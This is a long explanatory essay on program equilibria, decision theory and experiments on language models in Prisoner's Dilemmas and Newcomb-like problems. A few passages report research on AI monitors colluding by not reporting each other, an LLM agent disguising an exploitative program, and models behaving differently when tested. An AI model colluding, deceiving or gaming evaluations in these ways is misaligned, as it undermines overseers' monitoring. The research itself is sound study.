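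Two FairBots cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. By the same argument with the acts swapped, two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) analyzes what happens when one of these programs meets a FairBot that looks only for proofs up to a certain length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite acts. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and gets 5, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

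FairBot gets 3 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows how many points the program in each row gets.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
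|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second proof. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, it must show that FairBot's search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

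Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates, which some readers may think is wrong. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something worse, but it won't, so the person is formally playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a constant cooperator. Going out and spreading the virus would count as cooperating with it, but nobody would infect their friends for that reason.

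No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with all others. PrudentBot also does badly against an opponent that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects.

The main practical objection is that the programs may be unable to find the proofs. Barasz and colleagues accept that even a limited search might take far too long, and say they have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Cooper and colleagues add that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

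### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. But if each program simulates the other and copies its action, every simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids endless simulation with a small change. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without simulating anything, and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.1, each program's chain contains nine simulations on average. The rule resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action.

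To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose one author keeps the program and the other submits a rival that cooperates with probability c. The rival can't tell whether it is being simulated, and each run draws its own random numbers. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the rival's expected payoff is

$$1+4\varepsilon+(3-5\varepsilon)c-(1-\varepsilon)c^2$$

A rival that always cooperates (c = 1) gets 3, and one that always defects (c = 0) gets 1 + 4ε, so always defecting is no better than always cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. But a rival may do better by defecting occasionally. The slope of the payoff at c = 1 is 1 − 3ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/3, so a small amount of defection then raises the payoff. At ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting yields 2.6, but cooperating five times in six yields about 3.02. The payoff curve bends downwards throughout,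 so if ε is at most 1/3, no amount of defection raises the payoff. The program is therefore in equilibrium with itself if and only if ε is at most 1/3.

At ε = 0.1, a constant defector averages 1.4 points, well short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Oesterheld's program averages 0.9 against it, slightly less than the 1 point it would get by defecting, because it occasionally cooperates. This loss is small given that the program is easy to write and works even if the opponent is a neural network nobody can interpret. It can also cooperate with a FairBot that relies on proofs, and the two form an equilibrium.

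The method is harder to extend to three players. If every program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. At ε = 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 more, so the tenth level of simulation averages about 357 runs, and the process may never end.

Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can take points from player 2 or player 3, and should punish whichever of them defected first. Player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. But player 2 may have defected because it simulated player 3 and saw player 3 defect, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

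Cooper and colleagues' solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each program passes a shortened version of it to the programs it simulates, so every branch stops. With this shared randomness, simulation can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Simulation-based programs without shared randomness can't achieve every payoff covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

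### Running both programs together

In recursive joint simulation, Cecile runs the programs together repeatedly and only the last run counts, so the programs don't have to simulate each other separately. The example of the two donors used this procedure.

A single practice run would not be enough. Programs shown a practice run could infer that their current run was real, and would defect because their choice could no longer affect anything the other program did. If Cecile instead does another run with probability p after each one, no program can tell whether its current run is the last.

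Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to playing the game infinitely many times. Run k is the last with probability (1 − p)pᵏ⁻¹. This is also the weight of round k in an infinitely repeated game where each round matters p times as much as the one before, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the two games have the same equilibria.

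One such equilibrium uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the record shows a defection and defects from then on. If both programs follow it, each gets 3. A program that defects on a clean record gets 5 if the run is real, and otherwise brings about joint defection in the real run, for 1 point. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$3\ \ge\ 5(1-p)+1\cdot p$$

which means that p must be at least 1/2. At p = 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.04.

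The programs don't know whether they are real or simulated, but this self-locating uncertainty causes less disagreement here than in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A program can count the earlier runs on its record, so it never faces the same decision twice. Kovarik and colleagues show that thirders and double halfers therefore both assign probability 1 − p to being in the real run. Defecting would gain a program with a clean record 2 points if it is real and lose it 2 if it is simulated, so given this probability, it again cooperates when p is at least 1/2.

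Unlike the threat to Dr Evil, this method works on programs that care only about the real outcome, not about what happens to them in a simulation.

The programs cooperate only if there is no known last run. If Cecile can do at most 100 runs, programs in run 100 can infer that they are real, so they defect. Programs in run 99 can predict this, so they have nothing to lose by defecting too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first run.

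Recursive joint simulation can also sustain unfair outcomes. In one of Kovarik and colleagues' examples, a program is written to defect forever unless the other program lets it defect alone whenever the number of earlier runs is divisible by 10. At p = 0.99, this gives the exploiter about 3.21 points and the victim about 2.69. The victim does better by accepting this than by resisting, which would give it 1 point. In some games, both players can end up worse off than they would without simulations. Kovarik and colleagues doubt that this would happen often, because people would hand their decision to a program only if they expected to gain. But this choice wouldn't prevent the unfair split, because the victim still gains compared with joint defection.

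### Seeing only part of the other program

Companies rarely publish the full workings of their AI systems, so other agents may be able to test a system without seeing inside it, or may know only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. These can range from certainty about the opponent's identity to no information about it.

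Partial information about a program is provably useless if it doesn't reveal how the program will act. Suppose each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with a cooperative program would then swap it for a defector, and the opponent could not respond. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is joint defection. Testing a program in advance has this weakness if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

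Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight simple programs, including constant cooperators and defectors and a FairBot with a limited search. Joint cooperation was worth 2 points to each player and joint defection 0, while a lone defector got 3 and its opponent −1. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that was removed by the information it received. Each program estimated the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity, and cooperated if that probability was at least a threshold called its caution level. In each simulated population, programs that scored above average became more common.

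When the information reflected how programs behaved and the caution level was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was joint defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold for full cooperation was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information reflected similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

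The threshold may be sharp partly because all the programs in a given simulation had the same caution level. It also depends on an assumption about some matches whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The results are therefore stronger evidence that more transparency makes cooperation easier than evidence for any particular threshold.

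Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger, because AI systems meant to police one another could cooperate by not reporting each other. A developer could make such collusion harder by limiting what the systems can learn about each other, but that would also make desirable cooperation harder.

### Does this cooperation depend on one-boxing?

Kovarik and colleagues point out that superrationality generally requires siding with one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The methods described here don't, because each program affects what the other does through the code or simulation that the other sees. A causal decision theorist who submits FairBot causes an opposing FairBot to cooperate, and one who submits a program that defects causes it to defect. In recursive joint simulation, a causal decision theorist cooperates because the record of its action may influence the real run.

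CDT can also recommend cooperating with Oesterheld's program when the agent might be the simulation. Suppose a CDT agent cares about the real instance's points, forms its beliefs as thirders do and expects its other instance to cooperate. If it is real, defecting gains 2 points. If it is simulated, defecting makes the opponent defect too, and the real instance gets 3 fewer points. Being simulated is 1 − ε times as likely as being real, so cooperating is at least as good when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3. The calculation from the author's point of view gives the same limit.

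In a program game, however, the causal argument applies to the program's author, who chooses before the other program reads the code. Once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it would get 5 points instead of 3 by defecting, but its code makes it cooperate. A CDT agent that found the same proof and was free to choose would defect, much as it would refuse to pay the driver once it was safe in the city. A FairBot opponent could never prove that such an agent would cooperate, so it would defect and each would get 1. An author who follows CDT therefore has reason to submit a program that doesn't reconsider its choice, and to make sure nobody can change the program after the other side has read it.

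## What do existing AI systems do in these cases?

The copies, resets and readable programs discussed so far are idealised, and today's best-known AI systems only partly fit these cases. Those systems are large language models, which produce text a piece at a time in response to a prompt.

### How well do language models fit the cases?

Every instance of a trained language model runs on the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But instances normally receive different prompts, and each generates its words partly at random. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues say in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that an exact copy would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, which they think is rare in practice.

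An EDT agent can still have a reason to cooperate with a copy when their choices are sampled randomly. If it knows that it cooperates 90% of the time, its own choice tells it nothing about the copy's, but a language model may not know how often it cooperates. Suppose it assigns equal probability to instances like itself cooperating on this prompt 90% of the time and 10% of the time. Its own choice is then evidence about which rate is correct, and the chance that the copy chooses the same way is 82%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an EDT agent cooperates if that chance is above 5/7, so it cooperates here.

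A new session usually starts without any record of the last one. An operator who sends the same prompt twice therefore puts the model in the absent-minded driver's position, and sampling lets it make a new random choice each time. Ordinary sessions resemble this case less, because a date or file name in the prompt may show the model which session it is in. Some products also save notes between sessions, which restores part of the memory.

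Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a given prompt, as Newcomb's predictor might. Unless the predictor also controls the random numbers used to sample the model's answer, it learns only how often the model takes one box. If the model does so 90% of the time, a predictor that always expects one box will be wrong one time in ten.

An agent that has a language model's weights can simulate the model, but it can't easily read the model's reasons from them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that giving one network's weights to another as input would take too much computation. The weights would also be hard to interpret, partly because different sets of weights can represent the same behaviour. The agent is therefore very unlikely to find the kind of proof that FairBot needs.

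### Skill at decision theory and preference for a theory

A model can know what each theory recommends without favouring any of them. In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems that measured both skill and preference. According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models that scored higher on the skill questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability.

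The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that 407 of them have correct answers and that random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer.

The best models answer almost all of the skill questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, with answers from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, used where it refused. On a separate test of how closely models match expert ratings of arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, even the best model scores well below the estimated ceiling. A model may therefore apply EDT correctly and still be a poor judge of whether EDT is right.

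Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and safety, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. Stronger models may have found better reasons for EDT, or they may have absorbed more text by people who favour one-boxing, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

An answer that counts as favouring EDT may not come from EDT, because FDT also recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy. Some answers may also depend on views about things other than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum post about the system card, includes an example in which an assistant is checking a user's machine-learning program and notices that it will produce an agent that acts more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn the user, Opus 4.7 answered "no"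 all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model that favours EDT could also answer "no" on the grounds that an assistant has no duty to give this warning.

The forum post on one-boxing reports how models from early 2026 answered Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and the smoking lesion. According to its title, the major models took one box, smoked and gave heads a probability of one third. The combination of taking one box and smoking fits FDT, but not CDT or the simple form of EDT. But a model could have learned each answer separately from its training text, without applying one theory to all three problems.

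Bets on tails in the Sleeping Beauty problem could be another test, because a thirder who uses EDT accepts some prices that an agent following the best policy refuses.

### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

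| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%, always at 100%; the switch to always cooperating comes between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of answers when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Some of the time at every level, rising slowly |

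The models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to score more. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons that the players wrote before choosing. Individual gain was important at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as a CDT agent would, treating the other player's choice as outside its control. These written reasons may not have produced the choices, but they fit the pattern in the table.

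A similarity score doesn't specify what the other player does when it doesn't match. In a few cases, models assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for cooperating is then 5/7 again. More often, models assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. Defecting is then worth 1 point for certain and cooperating is worth three times the score, so a player should cooperate at any score above 1/3. Two models could therefore use the same decision theory and still start cooperating at different scores.

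A more serious problem is that most of the models largely ignored where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with scores supposedly based on different tests, such as personality questionnaires and moral dilemmas, and the choice of test made little difference. They also tried scores based on random coin tosses and die rolls, which are no evidence of how the other player will act. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An EDT agent should ignore such a score, so the other models weren't applying EDT correctly, even when their reasoning resembled it.

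In a further experiment, the models played one another using scores based on their real answers to four of the tests. The payoff was 1 for joint defection and 2 for joint cooperation. The table compares two types of score. One was calculated from how well the models' answers agreed, and the other was assigned by the models after they read each other's answers and reasoning.

| Basis for the similarity score | Average payoff, calculated score | Average payoff, models' own score |
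|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that the calculated scores led to almost constant defection. Yet the models rated one another as similar and cooperated much more. Their ratings may have been partly justified, since two models can reason alike and still answer a hard question differently. But similar reasoning about chemistry is weak evidence of similar choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

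Telling a model that it faces the same model is also different from telling it that the other player will reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the players are the same model. This distinction makes sense under both EDT and FDT, because two instances with the same weights can reason differently if their prompts differ.

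### Models that write programs for each other to read

A model's weights are unreadable, but the model can write a short program to play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying mainly on names like "tit for tat". Models made more mistakes on strategies that use random numbers.

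Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a new program after seeing their opponent's previous one, and the two new programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program also received its current opponent's source code and could analyse it while playing. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where that helped.

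In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage, and most agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The programs used their opponent's code most at the first stage, and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, since only about 10% of later strategies had no clear link to the opponent's previous program. But they mostly responded by reading old code before writing a new program, and rarely wrote programs that examined the opponent's current one.

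In a second game, two players collect coins on a grid. One deceptive agent studied its opponent's last program, then wrote one that predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. It planned to disguise this as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The agent's finished program contained a copy of the opponent's old rule and never looked at the opponent's current code, so it would have predicted badly if the opponent had changed its rule.

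The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which agents with above-average scores became more common. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

These results are only weak evidence that language models can reach the program equilibria that theorists describe. In a ten-round game, programs can cooperate without reading any code by responding to past moves, as tit for tat does. The same problem affects a further experiment, in which the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions suggested cooperating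 at first and using tit for tat when the code analysis was inconclusive. A one-shot game would be a better test because the programs would have no past moves to respond to.

### Learning agents in Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different acts and comes to favour those that bring higher rewards. Agents that learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies, according to 2021 results by Bell and co-authors, as summarised in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). A policy is ratifiable if no other act would do better once the environment has responded to that policy.

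Always taking one box fails this condition. Suppose the sure prize is $1, the opaque box may hold $10, and a perfect predictor responds to the agent's policy. If the agent always takes one box, the opaque box is full, and taking both would earn $11 instead of $10. An agent that occasionally tries both boxes at random will discover this, because the predictor doesn't respond to individual random choices. These random trials work like the coin tosses that overrode the programs' choices in the earlier thought experiment. The agent therefore learns to act as CDT recommends, even if nobody programmed it to.

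Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies instead. It is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent that can't assign probabilities to some possibilities chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is R, its expected payoff is

$$11-10R+p\,(20R-11)$$

This increases with p when the accuracy R is above 0.55 and decreases with p when R is below 0.55. In simulations, the agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one at R = 0.55, as it should.

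However, the agent had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It also faced none of the uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism is designed to handle, so any agent that compared the expected payoffs of whole policies would have made the same choices. The agent did learn in a separate experiment, where one of two options sometimes caused a disaster, but that experiment involved no predictor.

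Developers could unintentionally push a language model towards CDT by training it against its own copies. Suppose they collect a batch of answers to the same Prisoner's Dilemma, score each by its average result against the others, and reinforce those with above-average scores. If half the answers cooperate, the cooperating answers average 1.5 points and the defecting ones average 3, so training favours defection until every answer defects and earns 1 point. Scoring each batch as a whole would favour cooperation instead, because a batch in which every answer cooperates averages 3 points.

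In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games like this, scoring each answer separately. The model became more likely both to defect and to say in abstract discussions that CDT is the correct theory. The set-up was deliberately simple, so the effect could be much weaker in ordinary training.

### Do stated answers predict conduct?

The Kimi experiment suggests that a model's behavior and its stated views are connected, since training that rewarded defection changed both. But it doesn't show that a model's behavior can be predicted from its answers to a questionnaire. The experiments described here were played only for points, so they are not direct evidence of what models do when a user's money is at stake.

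Small changes in a prompt can have large effects on cooperation, even when only points are at stake. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores when Kundu and colleagues didn't say where the scores came from. When they named a test as the source, it cooperated at high rates from about 60% similarity upwards. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were rather than how similar. A single measure of how strongly a model favours EDT would not predict these changes.

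A user's instructions also affect how a model behaves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents all used the same model, but they mostly wrote defensive programs when told to cooperate and tried to exploit their opponents more often when told to deceive. Tests of how a model will treat its copies should therefore pair instances that have the same prompts and tools they will have in use. The results will still be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

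## Do human beings face choices with the same structure?

Nobody can copy a person, restore her to an earlier state, or predict her next decision by reading code. But the rival theories can also differ on weaker versions of these cases. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT recommend different choices whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and people often predict one another more accurately than that.

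### Could a real person face Newcomb's problem?

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has called Newcomb's problem "a science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face, even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life examples others had proposed and concluded that none of them was a Newcomb problem. He challenged his opponents to describe a real-life case fully and to explain why a rational person in it would believe the required probabilities.

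Neal responds to the challenge with a predictor that needs only present-day technology. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts each person's choice from how often people in their category take one box. Groups of people differ in most of their habits, so they very probably also differ in how often they take one box.

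Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in a person's category, it will correctly predict about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it has to randomise. If it predicts "one box" for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 14% or so of people in the larger one, it will correctly predict about 77% of the one-boxers and the same share of the two-boxers.

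The predictor can't learn these frequencies by asking people what they would do, because answers to hypothetical questions often differ from real choices. Neal suggests that the predictor first run fake sessions with a sample of people, using bribed witnesses to vouch for an accuracy it doesn't yet have. If the sample's choices would make that accuracy achievable, the predictor can announce it truthfully to later participants. If not, it tries again with a lower figure. Neal accepts that cost and ethics make this unlikely, but he needs only a case that people can easily imagine happening.

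Neal's harder requirement is that nothing a participant knows, including about herself, should change the probability that the prediction matches her act, whichever act she chooses. This fails if she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, as the philosophy student does. It can hold exactly if she doesn't know her category, and approximately if she knows it but has little idea how people in it choose. Neal calculates that if the announced accuracy is 0.7 and the categories contain 80% and 20% of participants, a participant should expect an accuracy of about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller.

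She also knows things the predictor doesn't, such as that she has a headache or has just thought of a clever argument. Neal treats such private facts as a second set of categories. In one of his calculations, someone with a private trait that a fifth of people share should lower the figure from 0.7 to 0.56. A predictor can limit the problem by keeping its categories secret.

EDT and CDT can disagree even when this requirement fails badly. In Neal's most extreme two-category example, a participant should expect the prediction to be right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore 0.769 if she takes one and 0.713 if she takes both. The expected value under EDT is $769,000 for one box and $714,000 for both, so EDT still recommends one box. Bermúdez's challenge therefore looks answerable, provided the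 participant regards herself as at least slightly typical of the people in the predictor's data.

### Should she take both boxes?

Neal thinks that she should, and argues from two other cases. The first is the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Even EDT can allow this if she already knows from her craving that she has the lesion. Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone has the same craving and knows the same facts, and the lesion instead inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The agent's craving is no longer evidence that she has the lesion, but her decision to smoke is. Neal says that she should still smoke, because smoking is as harmless as before.

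Ahmed and the philosopher Ellery Eells both dismissed this kind of lesion. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the link with cancer, so it could not work by influencing their choice between CDT and EDT. Neal replies by stipulating that everybody knows about the link. Eells assumed that rational people would all use the correct rule, with or without a lesion. Neal points out that, whichever side is right, many careful people have held mistaken views about decision theory for decades.

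The other case is what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor examines nobody individually. It estimates what share of a population would take one box. If the share is more than half, it puts $1 million in every participant's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn only that the share is either, say, 80% or 20%. Consider a participant who thinks the two equally likely and sees herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that she belongs to an 80% population is

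$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8$$

EDT therefore assigns an expected value of $800,000 to taking one box and $201,000 to taking both. But within any one population the opaque boxes are all full or all empty, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. This means the "why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing doesn't apply within a population.

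Neal thinks the predictor that uses categories is a more complicated version of the same thing. Unknown causes have influenced both the participant's choice and the choices of the people in the data. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, where the causes might include religion, family or the books people have read. He thinks that if the participant knew which causes these were, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

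A one-boxer can object that Neal compares each participant only with her neighbours. Suppose there are 100 towns of equal size, and the share of one-boxers is 80% in half of them and 20% in the rest. Across all 100, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A participant who doesn't know which kind of town she lives in has the same evidence as participants in all of them. A causal decision theorist will answer that leaving $1,000 behind can't move her to a better town, so the objection doesn't settle the original disagreement.

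Ahmed rejects the step from known causes to unknown ones. He was responding to John Pollock, who imagined that a gene explains the predictions and that a participant can take a test for it. Pollock thought she should take both boxes whatever the result, and so should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence about the box only until she sees the result. His position is consistent, but it implies that an EDT agent would normally turn down even a free test, just as the agent would pay to keep the large box covered in Drescher's version of the problem.

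FDT doesn't clearly favour one-boxing here. If the predictor relies on bowling scores that merely correlate with people's choices, the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent should take both boxes, just as it smokes in the lesion case. It has reason to take one box only to the extent that the people in the data reason as it does.

### Are similar people linked as copies are?

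Neal gives the example of Alice and Sue, who are embezzling money from their employer and will never meet again. Each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the last day, each can secretly replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Neither cares what happens to the other. This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and under CDT each should take the $1,000.

EDT may recommend leaving the payment alone, because Alice's choice is some evidence of what people like her do. Suppose she knows of *n* earlier embezzlers in this position, of whom half cooperated. If she treats her own choice as one more observation, cooperating raises her probability that Sue cooperates from 1/2 to

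$$\frac{n/2+1}{n+1}$$

With ten earlier cases, the probability that the choices match is 6/11, or about 0.55. Neal shows that, with these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating as long as Alice's knowledge amounts to fewer than about 1,000 cases. But the result depends on the enormous gain from joint cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT recommends cooperating only if the probability of a match is above 5/7. Even if Alice knows of only two earlier cases, one of cooperation and one of defection, the probability is 2/3, so an EDT agent defects.

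Ahmed argues that two people may share a way of deliberating, and that Alice can't find out what hers will lead her to choose until she has decided. But people share their deliberation only in part, unlike identical programs. If Alice cooperates because of an argument about correlated choices, her decision is evidence mainly about people who would find that argument convincing. With $1 million at stake, even a 2% chance that Sue reasons exactly as Alice does is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, but it isn't enough with the smaller payoffs.

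Neal points out that nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular, since Sue's choice is equally good evidence about any other embezzler. He therefore treats the case as another impersonal Newcomb problem. If an employer paired embezzlers at random from one population, those who cooperated would end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defected. Cooperators could end up richer on average if there were several groups with different habits and people met only members of their own group, but Alice doesn't choose her group by cooperating.

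He suspects that discomfort with defecting is a moral reaction to two people who care nothing for each other. Real people usually care a little, and that is enough here. Cooperating costs Alice $1,000 and gives Sue $1 million, so a CDT agent in Alice's position cooperates if she values each of Sue's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent.

### Does voting give a person reason to expect that others will vote?

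A single vote almost never decides a large election, so a selfish person seems to have little reason to vote. Ahmed considers the possibility that voters reason as EDT recommends, taking their own decision to vote as a sign that people with similar views will vote too.

Neal simplifies the case to a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Suppose a million people are eligible, and one supporter would gain $1,000 if it passed. Her information about the others is roughly equivalent to having seen 1,000 of them split evenly between voting yes and not doing so. For a CDT agent, her vote matters only if it tips the result, which has about a 25 in a million chance of happening, so voting is worth about 2.5 cents. For an EDT agent, deciding to vote rather than stay at home raises the probability that the referendum passes from about 48.7% to 51.3%, which is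 worth about $25. If she values the time it takes to vote at $10, she would vote as an EDT agent and stay at home as a CDT agent.

The evidential reason weakens as the voter learns more about how others will vote. If reliable polls show that 60% of people will vote yes, her own decision barely changes the forecast. The reason also depends on her seeing herself as a typical voter, which is harder if she is voting because of an unusual theory.

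CDT can explain her vote if she isn't completely selfish. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who showed in 2007 that altruism removes the puzzle. In a larger electorate, her vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if it is. If the referendum would benefit everyone by $1,000 and she values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent, her vote is worth about $25 under CDT as well.

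Neal also describes an election in which EDT gives strange advice. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the way she does, and that others don't. Her voting would then be a sign of high turnout among conscientious people, most of whom oppose her candidate, so EDT tells her to stay at home even if voting costs her nothing. A defender of EDT can accept this, since in the story her voting does correlate with more votes against her candidate. But hardly anyone would stay at home for that reason, so it is doubtful that ordinary voters follow EDT.

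### Could anyone copy a human being?

If someone could copy a person exactly, the evidence from programs would apply directly to people. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) asks whether physics allows such copying. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. That rules out copying a brain down to the last particle, but the details that affect a decision may be much coarser.

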